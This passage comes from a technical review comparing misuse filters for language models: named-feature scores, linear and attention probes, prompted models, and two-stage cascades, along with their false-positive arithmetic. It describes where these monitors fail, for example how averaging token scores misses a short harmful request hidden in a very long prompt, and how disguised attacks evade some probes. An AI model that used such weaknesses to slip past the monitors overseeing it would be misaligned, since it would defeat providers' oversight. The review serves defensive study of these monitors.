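The system subtracts discounted benefits from the score and flags a request if the total is above zero. It uses 28 weights, 16 of them for types of harmful action such as fraud or self-harm. Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 250 harmful and 250 benign requests.

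The worked example is the question "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", which scored −0.05 and passed narrowly. The harm that added most to the score, at 0.21, was "social deficits", which covers exclusion and damage to reputation, for people at risk of phishing. Financial loss to the same people added 0.07, though most readers would expect it to count for more than the social harm. A developer can immediately see that the difference comes from the labels, because the model rated the social harm as highly likely and the financial loss as moderately likely.

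Li and colleagues suggest that a business could make the system stricter here by raising the weight on financial loss. But none of the 28 weights covers the type of effect, so the business would have to add one. Anyone who reads the formula can see that this weight is missing, which is an advantage over a classifier with billions of weights.

The fitted weights are also open to criticism. Defamation has the highest weight of any harmful action, above harm to children, and a benefit counts for only about 8% as much as a comparable harm. Li and colleagues think the training labels may have undervalued helpfulness. A provider that disagreed with these priorities could change the weights without retraining the language models.

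The weak point is the features the system generates. Paid annotators judged whether these were plausible or reasonable, and accepted 76.5% of the affected parties and 73.4% of the likelihood labels for harms, but only 54.4% of the harmful effects. A statement of reasons based on these features would therefore often include a harm that the reader found implausible. The system can also miss a harm altogether. It failed to flag a request for a post persuading parents to give honey to infants because it never listed the physical danger to the infants. Changing the 28 weights would not reliably fix such an omission.

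Li and colleagues report an average F1 of 81.2 over their benchmarks. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. GPT-4 scored 81.6 when asked directly, and WildGuard, the best of the specialised filters, scored 71.7. These averages barely measure false alarms, because only WildGuardTest contains benign requests, and it accounts for about a tenth of the weight. A filter that flagged everything would score 100 on the other benchmarks.

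The explanations also take time to produce. SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds per request on one graphics processor, or about half that with its two models running in parallel. WildGuard took 0.22 seconds. SafetyAnalyst's delay may be acceptable for cases awaiting review, but hardly for every message on a busy service.

### Ten questions that a model writes for itself

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, October 2026) tests a much shorter list of features. A language model writes ten yes-or-no questions for a task and answers them for every item. Logistic regression then turns the answers into a score. Over 15 rounds, the model receives the misclassified items and each question's contribution to the score, and it proposes replacements for the weak questions. The method keeps a new set of questions only if it improves cross-validation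 accuracy.

| Task | Ten evolved questions | Asking the model directly |
|---|---|---|
| News topic (four classes) | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotion in online comments (seven classes) | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk (two classes) | 69.0% | 50.7% |

On news stories, requiring reasons reduced accuracy by more than eight percentage points. The model could already recognise sport or business stories, and ten yes-or-no answers left out some of the information it used to do so. On credit, the direct answers were barely better than guessing, because the model labelled 81% of applicants as risky when only half were. Butler and colleagues point out that this bias was visible in the separate figures for each class but not in overall accuracy.

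The credit result is weaker support for named features than it looks. The logistic regression learned from about 400 labelled applicants, while the direct classifier used none. The evolved credit questions were also mostly numerical thresholds that ordinary software could check, such as whether someone was using more than 40% of their available revolving credit. Deciding whether a user is asking for concealment requires judgement. Misuse may be more like the news task, where the model has already learned the categories, or the emotion task, where people disagree about the boundaries.

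For news, only one of the ten original questions remained in the final list, yet the original list had an accuracy of 82.7%, about the same as the final one. Two almost entirely different sets of questions therefore worked about equally well, so each set can explain how its own score works but can't give the only reason a story belongs in a category.

The method needs about 5,000 calls to a language model for training and then one call per item, the same as asking the model directly. Butler and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated model can corrupt otherwise transparent logic, and recommend testing the accuracy of the model's answers separately from that of the final score.

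### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to give a linear probe named features. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. This restriction tends to make each feature respond to a single recognisable kind of text. A person can read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name it, for example, "insults aimed at the reader".

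In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing trained an autoencoder with about half a million features and allowed 64 to be active for each word or word fragment. To classify passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence, they took each feature's highest value in each passage, kept the 1,000 features that differed most between harmful and benign passages, and fitted a logistic regression. With enough training data, this method did better than an ordinary probe. For harassment, as few as ten features were competitive.

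A score with ten features is short enough to print in a notice. Tillman and Mossing measured accuracy but did not test whether people could name the ten features or agree on when each was present. A feature's name is a guess based on the passages someone happened to read, and the feature may also respond to other things. Scores built on these features also transferred less well from English to other languages than ordinary probes did, so a feature that looks like "harassment" might be closer to "harassment in English".

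None of these three studies reports a TPR at a low FPR, and their test sets were too small to measure one. Tillman and Mossing had 373 benign passages for harassment and 300 for violence, so one false positive raises the FPR by about 0.3 percentage points. Butler and colleagues tested on about 100 items at a time. WildGuardTest has 1,756 requests, and even if all of them were benign, an FPR limit of 0.1% would allow only one false positive. So far, the evidence that inspectable features can work comes from false-positive rates too high for a filter that refuses requests.

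### Is a simple sum really understandable?

Rudin's *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) makes the best-known case for simple models. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the original unnecessary. Rudin therefore recommends using a model that people can follow in the first place. Simple models, Rudin adds, are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consists of meaningful, structured features.

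One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending and that takes more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the completed forms will contain an error, and a secret formula makes the errors hard to catch. Misuse filters can also have wrong inputs. If a language model answers each of the four questions in the points rule wrongly 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 19% of requests will have at least one wrong answer. The points rule at least displays the answers, so a user can object to the wrong ones.

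Rudin's argument about accuracy applies less easily to misuse filters, because they start with free text rather than the structured facts a lender uses, such as income and missed payments. Something has to turn that text into features, and if an opaque model does it, the argument against explaining black boxes applies to that model too.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton doubts that linear models deserve their reputation for being interpretable. The word covers several properties, and a model can have some without the others. A person may be able to work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, each input and weight may have its own meaning, and people may understand the procedure that fitted the model.

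The points rule has the first two properties. A linear probe has only the last, because its fitting procedure is well understood but nobody can follow thousands of activations by hand. SafetyAnalyst is somewhere in between. Every effect on its list has a plain meaning, but the list for a typical harmful request contains around 200 harms and as many benefits. Checking one total by hand would mean adding up about 400 products, so in practice people would read the top few and trust the rest.

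Lipton also warns that a weight's meaning depends on which other features are in the model. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on flu vaccination could be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. A weight describes how a score uses a feature and doesn't show that the feature causes harm.

When features are correlated, the weights can also change from one fit to the next. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each weight in a linear regression is about 2.3 times what it is with uncorrelated features, and logistic regression behaves similarly. Suppose "asks for concealment" and "names a system the user does not own" nearly always occur together. One month's training data might give them weights of 3 and 1, and the next month's 1 and 3. A request with both features gets 4 points either way, so the accuracy hardly changes.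 But the main reason given in the notice changes, so two users who send identical requests a month apart get different explanations.

A team can measure this problem by refitting the score on bootstrap samples and counting how often each feature ranks first among the reasons for the same request. If the order keeps changing, the team should either describe the two features together in the notice or merge them. Fixed whole-number points keep the explanations consistent between refits, but they don't make the underlying estimates more certain.

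Even a stable, simple score may not help people make better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this with about 3,800 participants in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants predicted New York apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict. But seeing the weights didn't lead participants to follow the model more when that would have helped. It also made them worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

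The result is a warning for appeals, although pricing apartments is very different from judging misuse, and trained reviewers might do better than members of the public. A reviewer who sees 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 might check the addition and miss that one of the answers is wrong. It seems safer to have reviewers read the request and answer the four questions themselves before they see the filter's answers.

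These arguments support only the claim that people can easily find out what a filter did when its linear score uses a handful of named features. That is enough to dispute a decision or locate a bug, but people may still need other safeguards to notice that the filter was wrong.

### Testing whether a stated reason is real

The easiest test is to recompute the logged totals. The arithmetic is exact, so a single mismatch means something outside the stated rule affected the decision, such as an outdated set of weights or an unrecorded second classifier. If an auditor recomputes 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and all of them match, the 3/*n* bound puts the true share of mismatches below about 0.1%. Asking the language model the same questions again shows whether its answers are repeatable, though a repeatable answer can still be wrong.

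An auditor can test whether a feature matters by setting it to zero everywhere, or shuffling its values between requests, and seeing how the decisions change. When Li and colleagues shuffled the likelihood labels in SafetyAnalyst, F1 on one test set fell from 88.8 to 76.6. Shuffling the severity labels left F1 at 89.1, slightly higher than before. A notice that cited the severity of a harm would therefore name a feature that made almost no difference overall, even if it sounded sensible.

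This test can mislead when features overlap, because the remaining feature can supply much of the same information as the one removed. The auditor should then remove related features together. For a filter with a tight FPR limit, counting changes among the highest-scoring benign requests is also better than looking at F1, since a feature might matter only for those requests.

An auditor can change the request to test how the language model answers the questions, which recomputing the score can't check. If the auditor deletes the sentence about written permission from the consultant's request, the answer to "describes an authorised test" should change and the total should rise from 3 to 5. If the total stays at 3, the model was basing that answer on something else, perhaps the consultant's professional tone. Rewording the request without changing its meaning should not change any of the four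 answers. The auditor can run the same experiment on a linear probe, but the result would show only that the score moved, with no named feature to explain why.

Finally, the features have to mean the same thing to different people. Suppose two reviewers judge whether each of 1,000 requests asks for concealment. Each says yes to 50, and they agree on 940 of the 1,000, mostly requests where the answer is obviously no. Both say yes to only 20 of the 80 requests that at least one of them marked. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This feature needs a clearer definition before anyone can judge whether the language model answered correctly. The annotator figures for SafetyAnalyst measure how often people found a feature reasonable, not how often two people independently chose the same one, so they don't show whether people apply its features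 consistently.

Once reviewers agree with each other, the team can compare the model's answers with theirs, concentrating on benign requests close to the threshold, where errors lead directly to false alarms. On a service for security professionals, one benign request in 100 might resemble the consultant's. If the model missed the described permission in 5% of those, the filter would wrongly flag 0.05% of all benign requests, the entire false-positive limit in the earlier example.

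## Comparing linear scores with other classifiers at the same false-positive rate

A score that gives readable reasons may be less accurate than one that doesn't, so a provider needs to know how much misuse the first would miss that another classifier would catch. Nearly all published comparisons test linear probes, which read a language model's activations. They suggest that a linear probe can come close to more complex probes if it combines its scores for individual tokens (words or word fragments) well. Language models often catch more misuse at low false-positive rates. None of the comparisons includes a score on named features.

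### Conditions for a fair comparison

The classifiers need to run at the same FPR on the same benign items. Signal A from earlier catches 37% of harmful exchanges at an FPR of 1% and 48% at 2%, so a looser threshold alone could make it look 11 points better. This easily happens by accident because researchers usually fix each classifier's threshold on one data set and report results on another, where the FPRs may shift by different amounts. The mix of benign items also affects the FPR.

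The studies also count detections differently. If a session contains ten harmful messages and a classifier flags one of them, its detection rate is 10% by message but 100% by session.

The hardest condition to meet is giving each classifier the same information. A prompted language model usually gets a written policy and no examples, while a probe gets thousands of labelled examples and no policy. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes trained on artificial data improved when given only 32 labelled examples from the same sources as the test data. With more such examples, the probes had a higher average AUC than the best prompted language model, which was given none.

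A linear probe also has access to everything the underlying model computes. Its formula is simple, but a probe on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters has much richer inputs than a linear score on words. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well linear scores in general would do.

### Probes for requests about cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues tested 13 probes and three language models on nine sets of prompts. They combined each classifier's nine error rates into one number:

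weighted error = Σ *w*ᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

The error on a benign set is the FPR, and the error on a harmful set is the share of attacks that the classifier misses. Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on ordinary benign prompts by 50, misses by 5 and false alarms on hard negatives by 2, so one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of misses. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare and they almost never want to flag an ordinary user. They accept occasional false alarms on hard negatives, although these prompts come from people with honest questions about security.

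The ordinary benign prompts are coding requests from real users. Some are short, and others include whole code repositories and average more than 900,000 tokens. The hard negatives include questions about famous security breaches and artificial conversations about security that never become malicious. The attacks also come in short, very long and multi-turn versions, and two further sets disguise the request.

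| Test set | Linear probe, mean | Linear probe, moving average | Selected attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives | 11.41% | 16.78% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 8.20% | 75.41% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
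| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short | 13.69% | 11.37% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn | 63.32% | 5.41% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Disguised, known methods | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Disguised, newly generated | 47.56% | 14.15% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18% | 8.63% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The weighted errors follow from the error rates only if a miss has a weight of 2, the same as a false alarm on a hard negative, rather than the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the errors would be about 12.3%, 8.5%, 4.2% and 3.1%. The attention probe and Gemini would still have lower errors than the two linear probes, but the linear probes would swap places, so it's unclear which of them is better.

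Each probe uses the threshold with the lowest weighted error on separate validation data, while the language models answer yes or no. The classifiers therefore run at different FPRs. For short prompts, this doesn't change how the mean-pooled linear probe ranks against the attention probe, because the linear probe has both more false positives and more misses.

Gemini and the attention probe are harder to rank. They miss the same share of short attacks, but Gemini flags fewer than half as many short ordinary prompts and about twice as many short hard negatives. The better choice depends on how many of a service's users work in security. Their weighted errors differ by 0.6 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty Kramár and colleagues report. Some of the sets are also small. The rates for multi-turn hard negatives are all multiples of 1/61, so that set probably contains only 61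 conversations.

The linear probes' disadvantage is more certain, at least for these test sets. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. When they resampled those training runs, the attention probe beat both linear probes every time. The resampling accounts for chance variation in training but not in the choice of test prompts.

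### Pooling explains most of the gap

The mean-pooled linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. The attention probe instead passes each token's activations through a small neural network, calculates a weighted average over every window of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. Any of these three differences could explain its lower error.

Averaging is clearly the problem for the very long attacks. Suppose a harmful request of 1,000 tokens scores 5 per token, and ordinary code scores −1 per token. If the request is part of a 900,000-token prompt that is otherwise ordinary code, the prompt averages about −0.99, almost the same as harmless code. No threshold could reliably separate the two, because the average scores of ordinary prompts differ from each other by more than that.

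The moving-average probe uses the same trained weights but combines the token scores differently. At each token, it averages the new token's score with the previous running score, and it keeps the highest running score. In the example, the running score would rise from −1 to above 4 within three tokens of the harmful request. This change alone reduced the miss rate on very long attacks from 99% to 2%, so the linear token scores contained the information needed to detect them. Miss rates on multi-turn attacks and known disguises fell to about 5% and 3%, respectively.

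About half of the 3.5-point gap in weighted error between the mean-pooled and attention probes comes from very long attacks. Most of the rest comes from known disguises and multi-turn attacks. The moving-average probe fixes the misses in all three, but it raises many more false alarms. One odd token can raise the running score sharply, and a 900,000-token prompt has many chances to contain one. The moving-average probe flagged about 14% of very long ordinary prompts and 75% of multi-turn hard negatives.

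Some of those false alarms may come from the threshold, which was set on validation data with no very long prompts or multi-turn hard negatives. Calibrating on such prompts would raise the threshold, which would reduce false alarms but increase misses. The study doesn't report the ROC curves needed to tell by how much.

The 99% figure is weak evidence against linear probes, because nonlinear probes had the same problems. An attention probe that pooled over the whole prompt missed 88% of very long attacks, and a probe that added up the highest token scores from 20 scoring functions flagged 82% of very long ordinary prompts. Adding very long prompts to the attention probe's training data reduced its miss rate to 1.3%, but training then took 22 times as much compute.

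The performance lost to linearity alone is harder to measure, because none of the reported probes combines linear token scores with the attention probe's pooling. The best hint comes from the short attacks, where averaging matters less. The linear probe missed about 14% of them, while the attention probe missed about 9% at a slightly lower FPR. Some of that five-point gap may still come from pooling.

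They may also reflect poor training. On a group of public data sets, mostly about ethics and news topics, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUC of 0.814. Logistic regression from earlier work, which is also linear, scored 0.944 on the same data, and the attention probe scored 0.975. The researchers attribute their linear probe's weak result to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. Fitting the linear score better closed about four-fifths of its gap with the attention probe. If the same settings also weakened the linear probe in the cyberattack tests, using a linear score lowers performance on short prompts by less than five points. But these are AUCs, and the gap could be wider at an FPR of 0.1%.

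### When averaging works and when it fails

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model, to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's response could have serious consequences. This category is broader than misuse because it includes ordinary medical questions as well as threats. The best of six pooling methods used learned attention weights, but plain averaging was only slightly worse, and it was the best method when training sets were small. Methods that relied on the highest-scoring tokens generally did worse.

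McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens. A patient's message about chest pain is serious throughout, whereas a harmful request can be a few lines in a large code repository. Their texts were also much shorter. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (April 2026) reports that conversations from the same collection average about 300 tokens.

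*Segment-Level Coherence* describes a filter for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its token scores are linear, but it is designed to reduce the false alarms that come from taking a maximum. Benign conversations between experts often contain the same technical terms as harmful requests, and a few high-scoring terms can set off a probe. The filter first averages the token scores over windows of 16 tokens. During training, it then averages the eight highest windows, so that a single burst of technical terms has less influence. A penalty applied only to benign exchanges discourages isolated high scores. After deployment, the filter smooths the scores as the text arrives.

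The experiments tested the detector on three language models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. These are the log-scaled AUROCs for the chemical weapons tests:

| Pooling method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention-weighted window | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Linear windows, weighted towards the highest | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Eight highest linear windows | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
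| Eight highest linear windows, with penalty | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The first row is an implementation of the attention design that did well in the Gemini study, but here it scored 4 to 9 points lower than the simplest linear method. Each team's type of probe did better in its own study, which may partly reflect how much tuning each design received. The results at least show that attention pooling isn't always better than a linear score at low FPRs.

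Requiring eight windows gains only one or two points. All three models improved, but for Llama 3.1 the gain is smaller than the variation between training runs. The choice of activations made a bigger difference. Most probes read the running total of all layers' outputs, and reading the output of the feed-forward layers instead improved the chemical results by 7 to 12 points. A team with a disappointing linear probe might therefore do better to try different activations before making the score nonlinear.

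In the main biology tests, the linear detector had a 36% higher TPR at an FPR of 1% than an earlier linear method, but the full AUC rose only from 0.974 to about 0.982.

One of the biology test sets may be too easy. Its harmful exchanges come from attacks on AI systems and its benign ones from WildChat, so a probe could score well partly by telling the two sources apart. The other set is a better test because it contains both harmful and harmless conversations about biology. *Segment-Level Coherence* reports that the detector still gets worse on long professional discussions full of technical terms.

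Only the mean-pooled probe is a linear score of the whole exchange, because averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activations. Taking the highest window score makes the overall score nonlinear, but this may help someone who checks a flag, because the score then comes from a particular passage. The detector for Llama 3.1 still has about 262,000 weights to interpret, though.

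### Linear probes against language models

McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes had an average AUC similar to that of medium-sized language models, with about a millionth of the computation. At an FPR of 1%, however, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. That probe appears to be the attention probe, which isn't quite a linear score, though the plain average came close to it on AUC.

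McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. Their tests may have been easier than real traffic, because GPT-4o labelled the conversations and the researchers discarded those where it was unsure or the stakes were ambiguous. The tests contain only about 3,200 low-stakes conversations, and the smallest set has 43, so a single false alarm there would push the FPR above 1%.

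Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being monitored. Retraining only the monitored model's last layer did much better, beating separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. Like linear probes, this method uses computation the model has already done, but it changes how the model processes its activations as well as how the filter adds them up.

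*Segment-Level Coherence* compares its linear detector with a fine-tuned version of the language model itself. This comparison is fairer than one with a prompted model because both classifiers learn from labelled examples. On the biology tests with Llama 3.1, both had a log-scaled AUROC of about 0.82. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, the fine-tuned model scored 0.74 and the detector 0.67. *Segment-Level Coherence* suggests that the detector did worse there because the conversations were short and "high-stakes" was loosely defined.

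These results make it hard to say that one kind of classifier is better at a low FPR. Linear probes do well when the training examples closely match the misuse a provider wants to find. Language models seem to have an advantage when the definition of misuse is broad or the test data differ from the training data. They can also use a written policy, which a provider can revise without collecting new labelled examples.

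### A recurrent probe for AI agents

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI tested probes on much longer interactions. Their Iris Cyber Probe reads the activations of Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters. It passes each token's activations through a small neural network and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens. The test data include 6,282 agentic traces, which record users' requests and the model's reasoning, responses and use of software tools. The researchers divided these traces into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation.

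They also tested the probe on CyberSecEval, with 1,000 single requests about attack techniques and 750 benign requests about cybersecurity. All partial AUCs below cover FPRs up to 10% and use McClish's scaling. The simplest probe they tested has the small neural network but no memory.

| Test | Iris | Probe without memory | GLM-5.3 Flash | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
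| Agentic chunks, partial AUC | 0.884 | 0.835 | 0.756 | 0.781 | 0.769 |
| Whole agentic traces, partial AUC | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| CyberSecEval, partial AUC | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.889 | 0.877 | 0.893 |
| CyberSecEval, full AUC | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.957 | 0.948 | 0.953 |

In the study's main result, Iris detects 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 detects 72.7% when each is limited to flagging at most 5% of benign validation traces. But on the test set, Iris flagged 10.8% of benign chunks and Kimi flagged 7.2%, so part of the 20-point difference comes from Iris's higher false-positive rate. Iris still does better on partial AUC, which compares the two over the same range of false-positive rates. Its mean TPR across FPRs up to 10% is about 78%, against 58% for Kimi.

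When Alfano and colleagues counted whole traces, Iris's advantage in TPR almost disappeared. At the same thresholds, Iris caught 94.1% of harmful traces and Kimi caught 92.6%, with FPRs of 5.4% and 5.9%. Kimi misses many harmful chunks but usually flags at least one chunk in a harmful trace. Iris's better chunk detection would help a provider that wants to interrupt an agent at the moment it does something harmful, but at these thresholds it makes little difference to a provider that suspends the session after the first flag.

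The gap is larger at stricter thresholds. With thresholds set to flag at most 1% of benign validation traces, Iris caught 80% of harmful traces and Kimi caught 65%, even though Kimi had a slightly higher false-positive rate on the test set. Tied scores may disadvantage the language models somewhat.

At the looser setting, Iris flagged 21% of the chunks labeled benign in harmful traces but only 0.8% of the chunks in entirely benign traces. An honest user would therefore see a false alarm rate far below the overall chunk FPR of 10.8%. Many of the flagged chunks that the researchers read in harmful traces appeared to be harmful, so their benign labels may have been wrong.

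Iris also had more information to draw on. It was trained on about a million chunks labelled by the same kind of procedure that produced the test labels, while the language models were given only a policy and the text. On CyberSecEval, whose requests come from a different source, the language models had higher partial AUCs. The mean TPR over FPRs up to 10% was about 75% for Iris and 80% for DeepSeek.

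Comparing the classifiers at their fixed thresholds would have hidden DeepSeek's lead over Iris in partial AUC. At the stricter setting, Iris caught 68% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek only 53%, but Iris flagged 15 of the 750 benign requests while DeepSeek flagged one. Iris trailed Kimi in partial AUC by 0.010, about the standard error of each classifier's estimate, so only the leads of GLM and DeepSeek over Iris look convincing.

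Alfano and colleagues didn't test a linear score. Even their probe without memory is nonlinear, because it includes a small neural network. Their results show that memory helps much more on individual chunks than on whole traces, and hardly at all on single requests. At the stricter setting, both probes happened to have an FPR of 0.98% on whole traces, where Iris caught 80% and the probe without memory caught 76%. A linear probe on the same activations might do about as well as the probe without memory, or considerably worse.

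AI companies use both linear and nonlinear probes, so their designs don't settle which is better. In Alfano and colleagues' overview of published probes, Anthropic's is linear, while Google's and the one OpenAI described in November 2026 both begin with a small neural network. OpenAI's then uses attention that gives less weight to older tokens, and it learns from labels for whole turns of a conversation. Even at Anthropic, the linear score doesn't have to work alone, since Cunningham and colleagues there got better results by combining linear probes with a separate classifier than from either alone.

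All of these tests are also far from an FPR of 0.1%. At that rate, a classifier could flag only about three of the benign agentic traces and none of the CyberSecEval requests. Iris, at its stricter setting, flagged about 3 of the 3,217 benign coding sessions, while the language models flagged none. This shows that a probe can raise few false alarms on easy benign traffic, but those sessions contained no harmful examples, so we can't tell how much misuse the probe would catch at the same FPR.

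### The missing test of named features

None of these studies measures how much misuse a score based on named features catches at a low FPR. The earlier tests of SafetyAnalyst, the ten evolved questions and the sparse autoencoder features that Tillman and Mossing used don't measure this either.

The closest recent experiment is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which used individual neurons inside open-weight language models to detect harmful text without training a classifier. Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons by reading automatically generated descriptions of them and the passages that activated them most. These detectors generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A described neuron is something like a named feature, though the description may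 be incomplete. The comparison suggests that choosing features only for their meaning loses some accuracy, but a linear score fitted to several of them might recover part of it.

Alfano and colleagues unintentionally came close to such a test. To label their data, they had a language model work through a fixed series of questions about the cybersecurity policy, exploring both branches when it was unsure. The model labelled a chunk only if every possible path led to the same answer. The questions form a decision tree rather than a weighted sum, but a person can still read them. Because the researchers used these labels as the correct answers, they couldn't measure how often the questions gave the wrong result.

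A direct test would have one language model answer the questions behind a named-feature score and, separately, rate each request from 0 to 100. The researchers would also train a linear probe on the same labelled requests used to fit the named-feature weights. They would set all three thresholds on the same benign calibration set for an FPR of 0.1%, then check the FPRs and compare the TPRs on new requests. Since the same model would answer the questions and give the ratings, comparing those two scores would come close to isolating the loss in TPR from reducing the model's judgement to a few stated features.

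The comparison needs a manageable number of harmful requests. Suppose the direct rating catches 60% of them and the named-feature score catches 50%, including 20% that only the rating catches and 10% that only the score catches. The 95% interval for the difference would be about 5 to 15 percentage points with 500 harmful requests, but would include zero with 100. Uncertainty in the two thresholds would widen these intervals, so the researchers would also need tens of thousands of benign requests, including enough hard negatives to report the FPR on them separately.

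## Using the linear score to block, or to select cases for a second check

A score needs to work at an FPR of 0.1% only if it blocks requests by itself. In a cascade, the score determines which exchanges go to a second classifier that uses more compute. It can then flag several per cent of benign traffic, because users see a refusal only if the second classifier also flags the exchange. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such a filter, in which the first classifier is a linear probe.

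### Measuring a score that only escalates

The false-positive limit for escalation depends on how much traffic the second classifier can handle. If it can check 500,000 of a service's 10 million daily exchanges, the limit is about 5%. The provider should measure partial AUC around that rate, perhaps from 2% to 10%. The range doesn't have to start at zero, because performance at 0.1% doesn't affect a cascade that escalates 5%, unless the first classifier's score also counts towards the final decision.

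Changing the FPR range can change which score is better. Signal B from the earlier example catches only about 1% of harmful exchanges at an FPR of 1%, so it is useless for blocking. But its average TPR over FPRs from 10% to 20% is 91%, compared with 83% for signal A. At an FPR of 5%, A still has a much higher TPR, so the choice between them depends on how many exchanges the second classifier can check.

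Test sets can give a poor estimate of how much traffic a threshold will escalate. At its looser setting, Alfano and colleagues' cybersecurity probe flagged 5.4% of benign test traces but only 0.56% of benign coding sessions. A provider that planned for 5.4% and got 0.56% would have about ten times the capacity it needed. Underestimating the rate would be worse, because exchanges would queue for the second check, so it makes sense to set the escalation threshold on live traffic.

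### Why multiplying the two rates is wrong

In the simplest cascade, the filter flags an exchange only if both classifiers flag it. Its overall rates are:

TPR = TPR₁ × TPR₂|₁

FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂|₁

TPR₁ and FPR₁ are the first classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates. TPR₂|₁ and FPR₂|₁ are the second classifier's rates among the exchanges that the first one escalates. Replacing these with the second classifier's rates measured on all traffic gives the right answer only if the two classifiers' flags are independent among harmful exchanges and among benign ones.

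Signals A and B meet that condition. Suppose B escalates 10% of benign exchanges and A then applies a threshold with an FPR of 1%. The overall FPR is 0.1%, and the overall TPR is 77.5% × 37.2%, or about 29%. At the same FPR, A alone catches 14%, and the best weighted sum of the two signals catches 25%. A weak first classifier can therefore improve a filter's accuracy as well as reduce its cost, if it makes different mistakes from the second.

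Real classifiers often make the same mistakes, because a benign request that looks dangerous to one is likely to look dangerous to the other. If *ρ* is the correlation between their flags on benign exchanges, the overall rate is:

FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂ + *ρ* × √(FPR₁ × (1 − FPR₁) × FPR₂ × (1 − FPR₂))

The following table assumes that the first classifier flags 5% of benign exchanges and that the second would flag 0.1% if it checked everything.

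| Correlation on benign exchanges | Overall FPR | False flags among 10 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | 500 |
| 0.05 | 0.039% | 3,900 |
| 0.10 | 0.074% | 7,400 |
| 0.14 | 0.1% | 10,000 |

A correlation of 0.14 is the highest possible for these two rates, although it looks low. At this correlation, the first classifier escalates every benign exchange that the second would flag, so the cascade prevents no false alarms.

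Correlation has the opposite effect on harmful exchanges. If the first classifier catches 95% of them and the second catches 80%, the cascade catches 76% when their flags are independent and 80% when the first escalates everything the second would catch. A provider therefore wants two classifiers whose flags overlap on harmful exchanges but not on benign ones.

The provider can avoid estimating correlations by treating the whole cascade as one score. Exchanges that the first classifier doesn't escalate get the lowest possible score, and the others keep their score from the second check. The Neyman-Pearson method works as before if the provider has already fixed the escalation threshold on other data. With 100,000 benign calibration items and a false-positive limit of 0.1%, the method allows 83 items to score above the final threshold. The second classifier scores only about 5,000 of the 100,000,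 so using a large calibration set takes much less compute.

### From re-used activations to a cascade

Anthropic's design began with a 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, which tested ways to reuse a language model's own computation to detect requests about biological weapons. They trained their classifiers on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them harmful. A linear probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the study. Applying the same kind of probe to each token and taking the highest value of a running average worked much better, because the rest of a long prompt no longer diluted the signal from a short harmful passage.

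The researchers then used each method to choose prompts for a classifier as large as the monitored model. The expected cost per benign prompt is:

cost = cost of first check + (share of benign prompts escalated) × cost of second check

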